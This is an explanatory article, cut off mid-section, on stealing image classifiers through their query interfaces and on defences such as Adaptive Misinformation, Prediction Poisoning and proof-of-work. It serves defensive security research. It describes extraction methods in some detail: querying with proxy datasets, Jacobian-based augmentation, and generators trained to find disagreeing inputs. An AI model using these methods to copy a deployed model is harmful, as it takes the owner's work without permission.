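# Returning wrong labels to out-of-distribution queries as a defence against model stealing

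## What is model stealing, and why do attackers send unusual inputs?

Model stealing, which many papers call model extraction, means copying a machine-learning model through the interface that its owner offers to customers. The attacker sends inputs to the owner's model (the protected model), records the answers, and trains a second model (the surrogate) on those pairs until it performs much the same task.

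Attackers have an opportunity to steal models because cloud providers such as Amazon, Google and Microsoft let customers query trained models over the internet, typically for a fee per query. *A Systematic Survey of Model Extraction Attacks and Defenses* (Zhao, Li and colleagues, 2025) describes this access as black-box, meaning that customers see the inputs and outputs but not the architecture or parameters. This gives the owner some protection, but every answer still reveals information about the model.

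Nguyen, Le and Le-Khac (2025), in *Stabilizing Data-Free Model Extraction*, distinguish two motives for stealing a model. A thief wants a surrogate that does the protected model's job well enough to compete with it. An attacker doing reconnaissance wants a surrogate that closely imitates the protected model, including its mistakes, to help prepare further attacks, such as inputs that fool the protected model. Research on theft measures an attack's success by surrogate accuracy, the share of test inputs from the protected model's task that the surrogate classifies correctly.

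One family of defences gives wrong answers to queries that look like an attacker's and correct answers to all other queries. This can only work if attackers' queries look different from those of benign users, who query the model for its intended purpose. Attackers' queries often do differ, because of where attackers get their inputs.

### Training a copy from answers

In *Knockoff Nets* (2019), Orekondy, Schiele and Fritz trained a classifier on about 6,000 photographs of 200 bird species. It correctly identified 76.5% of the birds in a separate test set. For any image, the classifier returns a probability for each species, and the 200 probabilities sum to one. This kind of answer is called a soft label. A service that returns only the most probable species gives a hard label.

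The attacker in this experiment had no matching collection of bird photographs and used ImageNet instead, a public set of 1.2 million photographs in 1,000 general categories. ImageNet includes only about 1% of the 200 bird classes, so nearly every query showed something other than those species. The protected model has no output for "none of these species". It distributes its probabilities over the 200 species whatever the picture shows, and the attacker stores the picture with those probabilities.

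Training then follows the usual recipe for a classifier, with the protected model's answers in place of human labels. For each stored image the attacker reduces the cross-entropy

$$L = -\sum_{k} p_k \log q_k,$$

where $p_k$ is the probability that the protected model gave to class $k$ and $q_k$ is the surrogate's probability for the same class. The loss is lowest when the two sets of probabilities agree. After 60,000 queries with randomly chosen ImageNet photographs, the surrogate of Orekondy and colleagues reached 68.0% on the bird test, or 0.89 of the protected model's accuracy. It had never seen a picture of more than 90% of the species.

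This result is surprising because many of the stored pairs make no sense to a human. The soft labels partly explain it. If the protected model gives a striped cushion 30% for one warbler and 20% for another, the output reveals something about which patterns the model associates with which species. The attacker also starts from a network pretrained on ImageNet, which already recognises general visual features, so the surrogate mainly has to learn how those features map to species. Developers use the same procedure legitimately, called knowledge distillation, to train a small "student" network on the outputs of a large "teacher".

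An input is in-distribution when it comes from the same kind of data as the training set. For the bird classifier, that means new photographs of the same 200 species taken under similar conditions. An out-of-distribution (OOD) input comes from a different kind of data. The difference is a matter of degree. A photograph of a sparrow from outside the 200 species is closer to the training set than a photograph of a kitchen, which is closer than a page of handwriting.

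### Where the queries come from

An attacker without the training set can use a public dataset in its place, as in the bird example. Such stand-in data are called proxy data. They are cheap, and the attack needs little skill. Orekondy and colleagues also tried the attack on a commercial service that reports facial characteristics, and for about $30 in query fees they obtained surrogates with 0.76 to 0.82 of the service's accuracy. Knockoff Nets is still a standard test, and *Model Stealing Through the Lens of Model Multiplicity* (2026) uses it as one of two extraction attacks. Knockoff Nets queries are usually OOD because the public dataset was assembled for another purpose, and any overlap with the protected model's task is a coincidence.

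Attackers send out-of-distribution (OOD) queries because they have no better data, and on a hard task the resulting surrogate is less accurate. Truong, Walls and colleagues (2020), in *Data-Free Model Extraction*, measured this loss on a classifier for CIFAR-10, a benchmark of small colour photographs in ten classes of animals and vehicles. The protected model was 95.5% accurate. Queries from CIFAR-100, a sister dataset drawn from the same larger image collection, produced a surrogate with 93.5% accuracy. Photographs of house numbers gave at most 66.6%, and handwritten digits at most 37.2%. The loss was much smaller on the easier task of classifying house numbers, where even random noise produced a surrogate with over 84% accuracy.

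Another method starts from a handful of real examples and multiplies them. *Practical Black-Box Attacks against Machine Learning* (2016) introduced it as Jacobian-based dataset augmentation. The attacker collects a small seed set, for instance ten images of each handwritten digit, asks the protected model for hard labels and trains a first surrogate. They then compute how the surrogate's output for the assigned class $c$ changes with each pixel (these derivatives form a row of the Jacobian matrix $J_F$) and shift the image a little in that direction:

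$$x' = x + \lambda\,\mathrm{sgn}\big(J_F(x)[c]\big).$$

Here sgn keeps only the sign of each derivative, and $\lambda$ sets the size of the step. The attacker adds the shifted images to the set, queries them, retrains and repeats. Each round doubles the set, so six rounds turn 150 seeds into 9,600 images. The attacker shifts images in the directions most likely to change the answer, in order to locate the boundaries between classes with few queries. In the same study, the surrogate learned nothing from queries of pure Gaussian noise.

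Jacobian-based queries stay much nearer to real data than random photographs do, because each new image is a real example plus some small steps, but they can still be detected. In *Defending Against Model Stealing Attacks with Adaptive Misinformation*, Kariyappa and Qureshi (2019) recorded the maximum softmax probability (MSP), the probability that a classifier gives to its top class, for different kinds of queries to a CIFAR-10 classifier. Ordinary test images mostly received high values, while Knockoff Nets queries from CIFAR-100 and Jacobian-based queries received low ones. The small steps add up over the rounds and lead toward regions where the classifier is less sure, so an image can be close to a real example in pixels and still receive a low MSP. The Jacobian-based method is also weak at stealing models. Its inventors designed it to map boundaries for later attacks, not to maximise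 surrogate accuracy, and *Efficient Defense Against Model Stealing Attacks on Convolutional Neural Networks* (2023) describes its success as limited to small datasets.

Data-free attacks do without real images altogether. The attacker trains a generator, a network that turns random numbers into images, alongside the surrogate. In the version of Truong and colleagues the two networks play a game over the protected model $V$:

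$$\min_S \max_G \; \mathbb{E}_{z}\big[\mathcal{L}(V(G(z)), S(G(z)))\big].$$

The generator $G$ is trained to turn noise $z$ into images on which the surrogate $S$ and the protected model disagree as much as possible, as measured by the loss $\mathcal{L}$. The surrogate then trains on those images to remove the disagreement, and the generator produces new images on which the two models still disagree. The objective doesn't reward images for looking like a bird or a truck, so the queries tend to be out-of-distribution.

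Training the generator requires a derivative through the protected model, which an outsider cannot compute. *MAZE* (2020) and Truong's method both estimate it by changing an input slightly and observing how the answer changes, which takes many queries. Truong and colleagues used 2 million queries to reach 0.99 of the protected model's accuracy on house numbers and 20 million to reach 0.92 on CIFAR-10, whereas Knockoff Nets works with tens of thousands. The query budget, the number of queries an attacker can send, therefore matters a good deal.

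Later attacks avoid the estimate by training several surrogates and generating images on which they disagree, since at least one surrogate must then differ from the protected model. This works with hard labels, but the results are erratic. Nguyen and colleagues found that one leading attack of this type produced a CIFAR-10 surrogate with 51.4% accuracy after 7.4 million queries and 74.1% after 8.8 million. An attacker with no in-distribution test images cannot tell which of these surrogates they have. Nguyen and colleagues propose a way of training the generator that reduces these swings in accuracy.

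### How far copying succeeds without a defence

Atli, Szyller and colleagues (2019) independently tested Knockoff Nets in *Extraction of Complex DNN Models* (DNN stands for deep neural network). They trained five protected models, queried each with 100,000 ImageNet photographs, and obtained surrogates with 75% to 97% of the protected model's accuracy. They also compared an attacker who received the full probabilities with one who received only the top class.

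| Task (number of classes) | Protected model | Surrogate, main reproduction (soft labels) | Surrogate, comparison with soft labels | Surrogate, comparison with hard labels |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| General objects (256) | 74.6% | 72.2% | 68.5% | 41.9% |
| Birds (200) | 77.2% | 70.9% | 54.8% | 18.0% |
| Retina scans (5) | 71.1% | 53.5% | 59.3% | 54.7% |
| Traffic signs (43) | 98.1% | 94.8% | 92.4% | 91.6% |
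| CIFAR-10 (10) | 94.6% | 88.2% | 71.1% | 53.6% |

The soft-label surrogates differ between the two experiments, by 16 points for birds, and Atli and colleagues do not explain why. Comparing surrogates within the second experiment is therefore safer than comparing them across the two.

Success also depends on how the protected model was trained and which proxy data the attacker uses. When Atli and colleagues attacked a small traffic-sign network trained from scratch, without ImageNet pretraining, the surrogate reached only 54.5% accuracy, compared with the protected model's 91.5%. Poorly chosen proxy data also reduced accuracy. When they queried the other four models with retina scans, surrogate accuracy fell to between 3.9% and 41.9%.

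Withholding the probabilities greatly reduces how well an attacker can copy a bird classifier, but gives a traffic-sign classifier almost no protection. Surrogate accuracy drops from 54.8% to 18.0% for birds and from 92.4% to 91.6% for traffic signs. Atli and colleagues attribute the difference to the number of classes, since a single label out of 200 leaves out more information than a single label out of five. That cannot be the whole explanation, because the surrogate for CIFAR-10, which has ten classes, lost 17.5 points, while the surrogate for traffic signs, which have 43 classes, lost less than one.

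Other evidence suggests that hiding probabilities gives the owner less protection. On the 256 general objects, Orekondy and colleagues found that surrogates trained on hard labels reached 0.76 to 0.84 times the accuracy of those trained on full probabilities, a smaller loss than Atli and colleagues found on the same dataset. Rounding the probabilities to two decimals made almost no difference. Attacks designed for hard labels have since narrowed the gap further. In *D-ADD*, Mei, Zhang and colleagues (2025) ran one such attack, the data-free DFMS, against an undefended CIFAR-10 classifier with 94.3% accuracy and got a surrogate with 89.0%. Hiding probabilities can slow an attacker on some tasks, but the top class alone is often enough to make a good copy. Defenders could still change the top class itself.

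### The defender's problem

A wrong top class hurts whoever receives it, so the owner has to limit the harm to benign users. Kariyappa and Qureshi write this as an optimisation problem with a constraint:

$$\min \; \mathbb{E}_{x \sim P_{\mathrm{def}}}\big[\mathrm{Acc}(f'(x))\big] \quad \text{subject to} \quad \mathbb{E}_{x \sim P_{\mathrm{def}}}\big[\mathrm{Acc}(f(x))\big] \ge T.$$

$P_{\mathrm{def}}$ is the distribution of inputs that belong to the protected model's task, such as photographs of the 200 species. The surrogate is $f'$, and the protected model with the defence switched on is $f$. The left-hand expression is surrogate accuracy, which the defender wants as low as possible. The right-hand expression is defender accuracy, the accuracy that benign users get, which must be at least $T$, a minimum the owner chooses.

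Both averages are taken over $P_{\mathrm{def}}$ only, so the floor doesn't restrict the answers to inputs from elsewhere. The owner can label a photograph of a kitchen as any bird without lowering the model's accuracy on $P_{\mathrm{def}}$, and an attacker who queries with ImageNet photographs trains the surrogate on those wrong labels. If attackers and benign users drew their inputs from the same distribution, the owner couldn't mislead only the attackers, because a rule based on inputs alone would mislead both groups at the same rate. Adaptive Misinformation, the defence that Kariyappa and Qureshi built on this idea, treats a low MSP as a sign that a query comes from outside $P_{\mathrm{def}}$.

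The defence then depends on the attacker lacking data like the training set. The usual justification, which Mei and colleagues give, is that someone with plenty of such data would have no need to steal a model. This argument is sound for labelled data but weaker for unlabelled data. An attacker may have thousands of suitable bird photographs but no expert to name the species, and those names are what the service sells. Atli and colleagues consider the assumption unrealistic for this reason, since attackers can get data from public datasets, search engines and data vendors. The assumption is easier to defend in fields where privacy restricts access to data. *Efficient and Effective Model Extraction* (2024) notes that even unlabelled in-distribution samples are costly and hard to obtain in such fields. Mei and colleagues make a weaker assumption, that benign users' queries as a whole resemble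 the training data more than an attacker's do, whatever any single query looks like.

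## How does Adaptive Misinformation choose between true and false answers?

Adaptive Misinformation, Kariyappa and Qureshi's defence, runs two networks on every input. The protected model outputs the class it assigns the highest probability, while the misinformation model is trained to avoid the correct class. The customer receives the protected model's answer if that model is confident about the input, and the misinformation model's answer otherwise. The defence keeps no record of earlier queries, so the choice depends only on the current input.

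### Confidence as a sign of unfamiliar data

The last layer of a classifier produces a score $z_k$ for each class $k$, and the softmax function turns the scores into probabilities:

$$f_k(x) = \frac{e^{z_k}}{\sum_j e^{z_j}}.$$

Adaptive Misinformation compares the largest of these, the MSP, with a threshold $t$:

$$\text{treat } x \text{ as } \begin{cases} \text{in-distribution} & \text{if } \max_k f_k(x) > t,\\ \text{OOD} & \text{otherwise.}\end{cases}$$

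With a threshold of $t = 0.90$, a photograph that the classifier labels "cat" with 95% probability passes, and one it labels "cat" with 70% probability fails.

The rule goes back to *A Baseline for Detecting Misclassified and Out-of-Distribution Examples in Neural Networks* (Hendrycks and Gimpel, 2016), which tested whether classifiers are less confident on unfamiliar inputs. It measured this with the AUROC, the chance that a random in-distribution input has a higher MSP than a random OOD input. This ranges from 50% for random guessing to 100% for perfect separation. The AUROC was 95% for a CIFAR-10 classifier with photographs of scenes as the OOD data, and 85% for a classifier of handwritten digits with printed letters as the OOD data.

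The same experiments exposed two weaknesses of the score. First, softmax exaggerates small differences between the classifier's raw outputs, so the classifier can be very confident about meaningless inputs. The digit classifier gave random noise an average MSP of 0.91, which would pass a threshold of 0.90.

The second weakness, which matters more to customers, is that MSP is also low for in-distribution images that the classifier gets wrong. Hendrycks and Gimpel found that on CIFAR-10, MSP separated correctly classified from misclassified images with an AUROC of 93%, almost as well as it separated CIFAR-10 images from scenes. A low MSP therefore means that an input is hard to classify, and an honest customer's blurred photograph can be as hard to classify as an attacker's irrelevant one.

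### Training the classifier to be unsure about outliers

To widen the gap between familiar and unfamiliar inputs, Kariyappa and Qureshi change how they train the protected model. They use a method from *Deep Anomaly Detection with Outlier Exposure* (2018), which adds a second dataset of outliers, $D_{\mathrm{out}}$, to the usual labelled training data, $D_{\mathrm{in}}$. Training then minimises

$$\mathbb{E}_{(x,y)\sim D_{\mathrm{in}}}\big[\mathcal{L}(f(x), y)\big] + \lambda\,\mathbb{E}_{x'\sim D_{\mathrm{out}}}\big[\mathcal{L}(f(x'), \mathcal{U})\big].$$

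The first term is the ordinary cross-entropy loss, which falls as the model gives the correct class a higher probability. The second term's target is $\mathcal{U}$, the uniform distribution, which gives each of $K$ classes the probability $1/K$. $\lambda$ is the weight on the second term.

If a classifier with ten classes gives an outlier image 91% for one class and 1% for each of the other nine, the second loss term is about 4.15. If it gives every class 10%, that term is about 2.30, its lowest possible value. Training therefore pushes the MSP of outliers down towards 0.10, while the first term keeps the MSP of real training images high.

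The outliers stand in for queries the defender has never seen, so the method works only if low confidence carries over to other kinds of unfamiliar data. It did carry over in the experiments in *Deep Anomaly Detection with Outlier Exposure*. With $\lambda = 0.5$, a CIFAR-10 detector that caught 95% of OOD inputs raised false alarms on 9.5% of ordinary images, compared with 34.9% without the extra training. A diverse collection of outliers fairly close to the training data helped most.

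A good part of the protection comes from training the classifier with outlier exposure, which makes it harder to copy even before the defence returns any false labels. An attacker who sends outliers to such a model gets nearly equal probabilities for all classes, and these carry little information. Kariyappa and Qureshi ran an ablation study, removing parts of the defence to see what each contributes. They used FashionMNIST, a set of small greyscale pictures of clothing in ten classes. With no misinformation returned, the surrogate reached 65.87% accuracy when the protected model had ordinary training and 39.47% when it had outlier exposure.

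### A second network that avoids the right class

The false answers come from the misinformation model, $g$. It trains on the same labelled images as the protected model, but with a loss that penalises the correct class:

$$\mathbb{E}_{(x,y)\sim D_{\mathrm{in}}}\big[-\log\big(1 - g_y(x)\big)\big].$$

Here $g_y(x)$ is the probability that $g$ gives to the true class $y$. The loss is 2.30 when this probability is 90%, 0.11 when it is 10%, and zero when it is zero. In the preprint, Kariyappa and Qureshi call this reverse cross-entropy, because it is the usual cross-entropy loss with $1-g$ in place of $g$.

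The loss doesn't specify which wrong class $g$ should choose. For a picture of a cat, "ship", "frog" and an even spread over the nine wrong classes are equally good answers. The training data also contains no outliers, so $g$'s answer to an attacker's photograph of a kitchen depends on how its training on classes such as cats and ships generalises to kitchens. Training $g$ still helps. When Kariyappa and Qureshi replaced it with a network with random parameters, the defence had a worse trade-off between defender accuracy and surrogate accuracy.

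They describe the false answers as uncorrelated with the true ones, so that an attacker learns nothing about the protected model from them. Their evidence is the Hellinger distance between the two sets of probabilities,

$$H(p, q) = \sqrt{1 - \sum_k \sqrt{p_k q_k}},$$

which is zero when the two are identical and one when they share no class. On handwritten digits the distance was larger for Adaptive Misinformation than for a rival defence set to the same defender accuracy, 92%.

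A large distance shows that the answers differ, but not that they are unrelated. A network that always answered "dog" for cats and "ship" for trucks would have a distance near one, and anyone who worked out the pattern could reverse it. With only two classes, a network that reliably gave the wrong one would reveal the right one every time. The smallest tasks in the experiments have ten classes, so ruling out one wrong class still leaves nine possibilities.

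### The switch between the two networks

The customer receives a weighted average of the two networks' probabilities:

$$y' = (1-a)\,f(x) + a\,g(x), \qquad a = \frac{1}{1+\exp\big(v\,(\mathrm{MSP}-t)\big)}.$$

The weight $a$ is the share of misinformation in the answer. It is one half when the MSP equals the threshold and falls towards zero as the MSP rises further. The parameter $v$ controls how sharply $a$ changes. Kariyappa and Qureshi describe the mechanism as gradual, but they set $v = 1000$ in all their experiments, which makes the change almost a step.

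Suppose that $t = 0.90$ and that a ten-class protected model's top label for an image is "cat". It assigns 1% to "ship", while the misinformation model assigns 0% to "cat" and 80% to "ship". The table shows what the customer receives at four levels of the protected model's confidence.

| MSP (confidence in "cat") | Weight $a$ | "Cat" in the answer | "Ship" in the answer | Hard label |
|---|---|---|---|---|
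| 0.92 | 0.000000002 | 92% | 1% | cat |
| 0.901 | 0.27 | 66% | 22% | cat |
| 0.899 | 0.73 | 24% | 59% | ship |
| 0.89 | 0.99995 | 0% | 80% | ship |

The blend is in effect a switch, because the weight goes from 1% to 99% as the MSP falls from about 0.905 to 0.895, a band less than 0.01 wide. Few images fall inside that band. For the rest, the customer gets almost entirely one network's answer.

If a service returns only hard labels, its customers can't see even the narrow band. They see "cat" for the first two rows and "ship" for the last two. The label changes just below the threshold, at a point that depends on the misinformation model's confidence. If that model gave "ship" a probability of only 30%, customers would still see "cat" at 0.899, but not at 0.898.

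Raising $t$ makes the defence stricter. For example, an image with an MSP of 0.85 passes when the threshold is 0.80 but fails when it is 0.90. Kariyappa and Qureshi state the opposite, that lowering the threshold catches more OOD inputs. In both the 2019 preprint and the CVPR conference version, this contradicts the rule printed a page earlier. Their statement would be correct for a score that rises with unfamiliarity, such as one minus the MSP. They are right that a stricter threshold misleads more attackers and also more benign users.

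The owner can measure defender accuracy in advance by running the defence on held-out in-distribution images for every value of $t$, then choose the strictest threshold that keeps this accuracy above the floor $T$. Surrogate accuracy is harder to predict because it depends on data that only the attacker has.

### Tests on four image tasks

Kariyappa and Qureshi tested the defence on four classifiers. They used LeNet, a small early network, for digits and for clothing, and the 18-layer ResNet-18 for the two sets of colour photographs. Each Knockoff Nets attack sent 50,000 queries from one proxy dataset.

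| Task (number of classes) | Protected model's accuracy | Attacker's proxy data | Defender's outliers |
|---|---|---|---|
| Handwritten digits, MNIST (10) | 99.4% | Handwritten letters (EMNIST Letters) | Handwritten Japanese characters (KMNIST) |
| Clothing, FashionMNIST (10) | 91.47% | Handwritten characters (EMNIST) | Handwritten Japanese characters (KMNIST) |
| Animals and vehicles, CIFAR-10 (10) | 93.6% | CIFAR-100 | ImageNet |
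| Flowers-17 (17) | 98.2% | ImageNet | Indoor scenes (Indoor67) |

The set-up otherwise favours the attacker, whose surrogate has the same architecture as the protected model and, for the photograph tasks, starts from a network pretrained on ImageNet. However, the defender benefits from outliers that resemble the attacker's queries. Although the two never come from the same dataset, both are handwriting for the digit and clothing tasks, and both are general photographs for CIFAR-10. An owner who guessed wrongly about the kind of data to expect might benefit less.

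Surrogate accuracy fell by up to 40%, the largest drop on any task, while defender accuracy fell by less than 0.5%. These figures are most likely percentage points, because Kariyappa and Qureshi give their other differences in percentage points.

The defender loses little accuracy partly because most images with a low MSP are hard to classify, and the classifier would have got many of them wrong anyway. In an invented example, a classifier gets 936 of 1,000 test images right, and 40 images fall below the MSP threshold. If 36 of those 40 were already misclassified, only four correct answers become wrong, and accuracy drops by 0.4 points. But 4% of benign queries have received a deliberately false answer, which is ten times the loss in accuracy. A loss of under half a point in accuracy therefore doesn't mean that the false-alarm rate is under half a per cent.

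The most striking comparison is on Flowers-17, where Adaptive Misinformation cut surrogate accuracy to 14.3%, not far above the 6% expected from random guessing among 17 classes. At the same defender accuracy, an earlier defence, Prediction Poisoning, left the surrogate at 63.6%.

However, that defender accuracy was about 91%, compared with 98.2% for the undefended classifier. Reducing the surrogate's accuracy to 14.3% therefore lowers the defender's accuracy by about seven points and causes about five times as many mistakes for benign users. The half-point loss came from a different threshold setting, so the two results cannot be combined into a single claim about the defence.

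### Why two earlier defences did worse

Kariyappa and Qureshi compared their scheme with two defences that alter the answers to all queries, without trying to tell attackers from customers. The older of the two is Deceptive Perturbations, from Lee, Edwards and colleagues (2018), in *Defending Against Machine Learning Model Stealing Attacks Using Deceptive Perturbations*. It distorts the probabilities but aims to leave the top class in place, so that customers who only need a label lose almost nothing. Each probability $y_j$ becomes

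$$\hat y_j = \alpha\Big(y_j - \beta\big(s(\gamma\, s^{-1}(y_j)) - \tfrac12\big)\Big),$$

where $s$ is the sigmoid function, $\beta$ sets the size of the distortion, $\gamma$ sets its shape, and $\alpha$ rescales the results so that they sum to one.

The formula lowers large probabilities and raises small ones. With $\beta = 1$ and $\gamma = 0.2$, a ten-class answer that gives one class 91% and the others 1% each changes to about 28% for the first class and 8% for each of the others. Several original values can produce the same distorted value, so the formula is hard to reverse. Lee and colleagues tried to reverse it with a small neural network, but this didn't help the attacker.

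But the attacker doesn't need to undo the distortion, since the top class is still correct. In the CIFAR-10 tests of Lee and colleagues, surrogates trained on the distorted probabilities agreed with the protected model on only 40% of images. A surrogate trained only on the labels agreed on 78%, compared with 82% for one trained on an undefended model. Without the probabilities, the attacker needed about four times as many queries to reach the same agreement. Kariyappa and Qureshi likewise found that Deceptive Perturbations gave only slightly more protection than no defence when the attacker used labels alone.

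Prediction Poisoning is willing to change the top class. Orekondy, Schiele and Fritz (2019), in *Prediction Poisoning*, start from how a surrogate learns. In each training step the attacker adjusts the surrogate's parameters in the direction that best reduces the loss on the stored answers. For a true answer $y$ that direction is $G^{T}y$, where the matrix $G$ contains the derivatives of the surrogate's log-probabilities with respect to its parameters. The defender looks for a false answer $\tilde y$ that turns the step as far as possible from its proper course:

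$$\max_{\tilde y}\;\left\|\frac{G^{T}\tilde y}{\|G^{T}\tilde y\|} - \frac{G^{T}y}{\|G^{T}y\|}\right\|^2 \quad\text{subject to}\quad \mathrm{dist}(y,\tilde y)\le\epsilon.$$

The limit $\epsilon$ restricts how far the false answer may differ from the true one. The defender cannot see the attacker's network, so it computes $G$ from a substitute network, which worked best with random, untrained parameters. For each class, the defender computes how far an answer of 100% for that class would turn the attacker's training step. It then takes the answer that turns the step furthest and mixes it with the true one, as far as $\epsilon$ allows.

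Adaptive Misinformation did reasonably well in its paper's own tests. On handwritten digits, it reduced the Knockoff Nets surrogate's accuracy from 99.1% to 69.8% and the defender's accuracy by less than one point. On the 200 bird species, it reduced the surrogate's accuracy from 65.1% to 41.9% and the defender's by two points.

Like Adaptive Misinformation, Prediction Poisoning returns a weighted average, $(1-\alpha)f(x) + \alpha\eta$, but with a harmful distribution $\eta$ in place of $g$. The important difference is the weight, which Adaptive Misinformation sets from the MSP of each query, so it can be nearly one for an attacker and nearly zero for a customer. Prediction Poisoning applies the same limit on distortion to everyone, so the owner cannot mislead attackers more without also misleading customers more. In Kariyappa and Qureshi's comparison, defender accuracy under Prediction Poisoning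 dropped steeply towards zero as they increased the distortion.

Surrogate accuracy stayed close to 50% for digits and flowers even when the defender's accuracy had reached zero. Kariyappa and Qureshi attribute this to the part of the true answer that remains in the average. If the protected model gives "cat" 90% and the defender mixes in a 100% "ship" answer with a weight of 60%, the result is about 60% "ship" and 36% "cat". The hard label is wrong, but a surrogate trained on the probabilities still learns that the image looks much like a cat. Switching fully to the second network removes this information.

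Their ablation study supports the explanation. When they dropped the MSP test and mixed a fixed share of $g$ into every answer, defender accuracy again fell sharply while the surrogate remained accurate. However, the gap between Adaptive Misinformation and Prediction Poisoning may be partly due to outlier exposure, which alone lowered the clothing surrogate's accuracy by 26 points. Kariyappa and Qureshi do not state whether the classifiers behind Prediction Poisoning were also trained with it. If they were not, some of the gap comes from outlier exposure rather than the false labels.

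Adaptive Misinformation also needs less computation than Prediction Poisoning. It adds one pass through a second network, which keeps the total below double the original computation, while Prediction Poisoning has to compute derivatives for every query.

### Weaker results against Jacobian-based queries

Adaptive Misinformation's advantage over Prediction Poisoning shrank when the attacker generated queries from a few real examples instead of using a public dataset. Kariyappa and Qureshi gave this attacker 150 real images and six rounds of Jacobian-based augmentation. Adaptive Misinformation still had the better trade-off when the attacker trained on the returned probabilities. It was "comparable or slightly better" when the attacker kept only the top class, which sometimes produced the better surrogate in this attack.

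*Defending Against Model Stealing Attacks with Adaptive Misinformation* doesn't explain the difference between the two attacks' results. One possible reason is that the Jacobian-based attack starts from in-distribution images, so some of its early queries would pass the threshold and receive true labels. Another is that this attack is weak even without a defence, which leaves less to prevent. When Orekondy and colleagues tested both attacks on undefended CIFAR-10 classifiers, the Jacobian-based surrogate reached 28.6% accuracy and the Knockoff Nets surrogate 78.7%. The gap was much smaller on digits, at 89.2% against 99.1%.

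The two papers also report different results on whether attackers do better with probabilities or with hard labels alone. Kariyappa and Qureshi found that a Knockoff Nets attacker did worse with hard labels, against both their own defence and Prediction Poisoning. Orekondy and colleagues found that hard labels worked best against Prediction Poisoning, although the defence still lowered the surrogate's accuracy on CIFAR-10 by nine points. On this evidence, a model owner cannot assume that either returning probabilities or returning only labels is safer.

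### Benign users and attackers outside the tests

The benign queries in these experiments are test images from the same collection as the training images. Real customers also send photographs that are badly lit, taken from odd angles or made with a different camera, and these can have a low MSP even when they belong to the task. If the network correctly labels a customer's blurred tulip with 70% confidence and the threshold is 0.90, the customer instead gets an answer from a network trained to avoid "tulip". Kariyappa and Qureshi didn't test this, and the accuracy floor $T$ doesn't protect such customers if the owner measures accuracy only on clean test images.

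The defence probably reduces accuracy for legitimate users more on difficult tasks. All four protected models in the study were at least 91% accurate and had at most 17 classes. Hendrycks and Gimpel found that MSP was worse at separating a classifier's right answers from its wrong ones when the classifier's error rate was higher. The AUROC was 97% for digits, 93% for CIFAR-10 and 87% for CIFAR-100, where the classifier got a fifth of the images wrong. A classifier of 200 bird species that is right three times out of four will often be unsure about ordinary images of those species.

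Some customers also use the probabilities themselves, for example to send doubtful medical images to a doctor. Kariyappa and Qureshi acknowledge that defences of this kind, including theirs, don't suit anyone who relies on confidence scores. The defence replaces the classifier's low-confidence answers, and the misinformation model may give a wrong class a high probability. A hospital where doctors review only cases below 80% could therefore receive a false diagnosis with 95% confidence, which no doctor would check.

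The study uses a single proxy dataset for the attacker in each task, and the choice of dataset can matter as much as the defence. Against undefended clothing classifiers, Knockoff Nets reached 69.2% in tests by Orekondy and colleagues, but only 34.8% in *Protecting DNNs from Theft Using an Ensemble of Diverse Models* (Kariyappa, Prakash and Qureshi, 2021), which used handwritten digits as queries and a different network.

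The closest proxy data in the 2020 study are the CIFAR-100 images that the attacker sends to the CIFAR-10 classifier, and the two datasets share no classes. An attacker with unlabelled images of the classifier's own classes would be a harder test, because Adaptive Misinformation would answer most of those queries truthfully. Lee and colleagues had already given their attacker such images.

Between these extremes, MSP gradually becomes less effective. Hendrycks and Gimpel trained a network to label parts of speech in newspaper text. MSP distinguished tweets from newspaper text with an AUROC of 80%, but for blog posts, which are closer in style to newspapers, the AUROC was 61%, not much better than guessing. *MISLEADER* (2025) proposes a defence that doesn't assume attackers' queries are OOD. It calls that assumption "increasingly unreliable", partly because modern models train on such diverse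 data. When a model's training data covers more kinds of input, fewer of the inputs an attacker can send are OOD.

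## What other ways are there to produce the wrong answers?

Adaptive Misinformation uses a second network to answer suspicious queries. An owner could instead refuse to answer them, return a random label, or train the protected model itself to give uninformative answers to unfamiliar images. These options differ in what they reveal to an attacker, how much they cost to run, and how they affect customers whose queries look suspicious.

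### Refusing, misleading or charging

*Efficient Model Stealing Defense with Noise Transition Matrix* (Wu, Fu and colleagues, 2024) points out that an owner who detects abnormal queries can discard the requests or corrupt the outputs. Refusal is safer for customers, because someone who gets no answer knows to look for one elsewhere, but it helps the attacker. Suppose an attacker sends 50,000 photographs and the service flags 40,000 of them. If the service refuses those, the attacker has 10,000 correctly labelled images and knows which kinds of picture to collect next, whereas if it mislabels them, the attacker has 50,000 labelled images and no indication of which labels are wrong, though most of them are.

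Random labels take the least computation to produce, since they need no second network. But if the service draws a new label for every request, an attacker who sends the same image twice may get two different answers, which reveals the defence. A misinformation network always gives the same answer to the same image, so repeating a query doesn't expose it. However, the owner has to train and run the extra network.

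A model can also be trained to give uninformative answers to out-of-distribution queries, such as nearly equal probabilities for every class, as outlier exposure already does. After training, this needs neither a detector nor a second network. However, an attacker who sees the probabilities can recognise and discard these answers, and one who sees only hard labels still learns which class was slightly ahead, which can be useful.

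The owner can also answer truthfully but make the answers slower to obtain. *Increasing the Cost of Model Extraction with Calibrated Proof of Work* (Dziedzic, Lu and colleagues, 2022) proposes that the customer's computer solve a puzzle before the service releases a prediction. The puzzle is to find a string that gives a message a digest starting with $k$ zero bits, which takes about $2^k$ attempts on average. The service raises $k$ as a customer's queries reveal more about the training data. In tests, querying took at most twice as long for legitimate users and up to a hundred times as long for attackers. A false alarm therefore delays a customer's answers without making them less accurate, but an attacker willing to do the extra computation still gets correct labels.

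### Five models that disagree about unfamiliar images

In 2021, Kariyappa and colleagues proposed the Ensemble of Diverse Models, a defence consisting of five classifiers for the same task. All five learn to label in-distribution images correctly but to give conflicting labels to OOD images. A secret rule selects one classifier to answer each query, based on the content of the image, and the defence does not deliberately falsify the answer.

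The owner trains the $N$ models together, using labelled images $D_{\mathrm{in}}$ and a set of outliers $D_{\mathrm{out}}$, by minimising

$$\mathbb{E}_{(x,y)\sim D_{\mathrm{in}}}\Big[\frac1N\sum_{i=1}^{N}\mathcal{L}(f_i(x),y)\Big]+\lambda_D\,\mathbb{E}_{x'\sim D_{\mathrm{out}}}\big[\mathrm{DivLoss}(x')\big].$$

The first term is the average cross-entropy of the models, which keeps each of them accurate. The second term penalises agreement on outliers. It builds on the cosine similarity between two sets of probabilities, which is 1 when they are identical and 0 when they have no class in common. The coherence of the ensemble is the highest similarity between any two of its members:

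$$\mathrm{coherence}(x')=\max_{a\neq b}\;\cos\big(f_a(x'),f_b(x')\big).$$

A maximum is awkward for training because it depends on only one pair at a time and changes abruptly when another pair takes over. Kariyappa and colleagues therefore use a smooth approximation that includes every pair:

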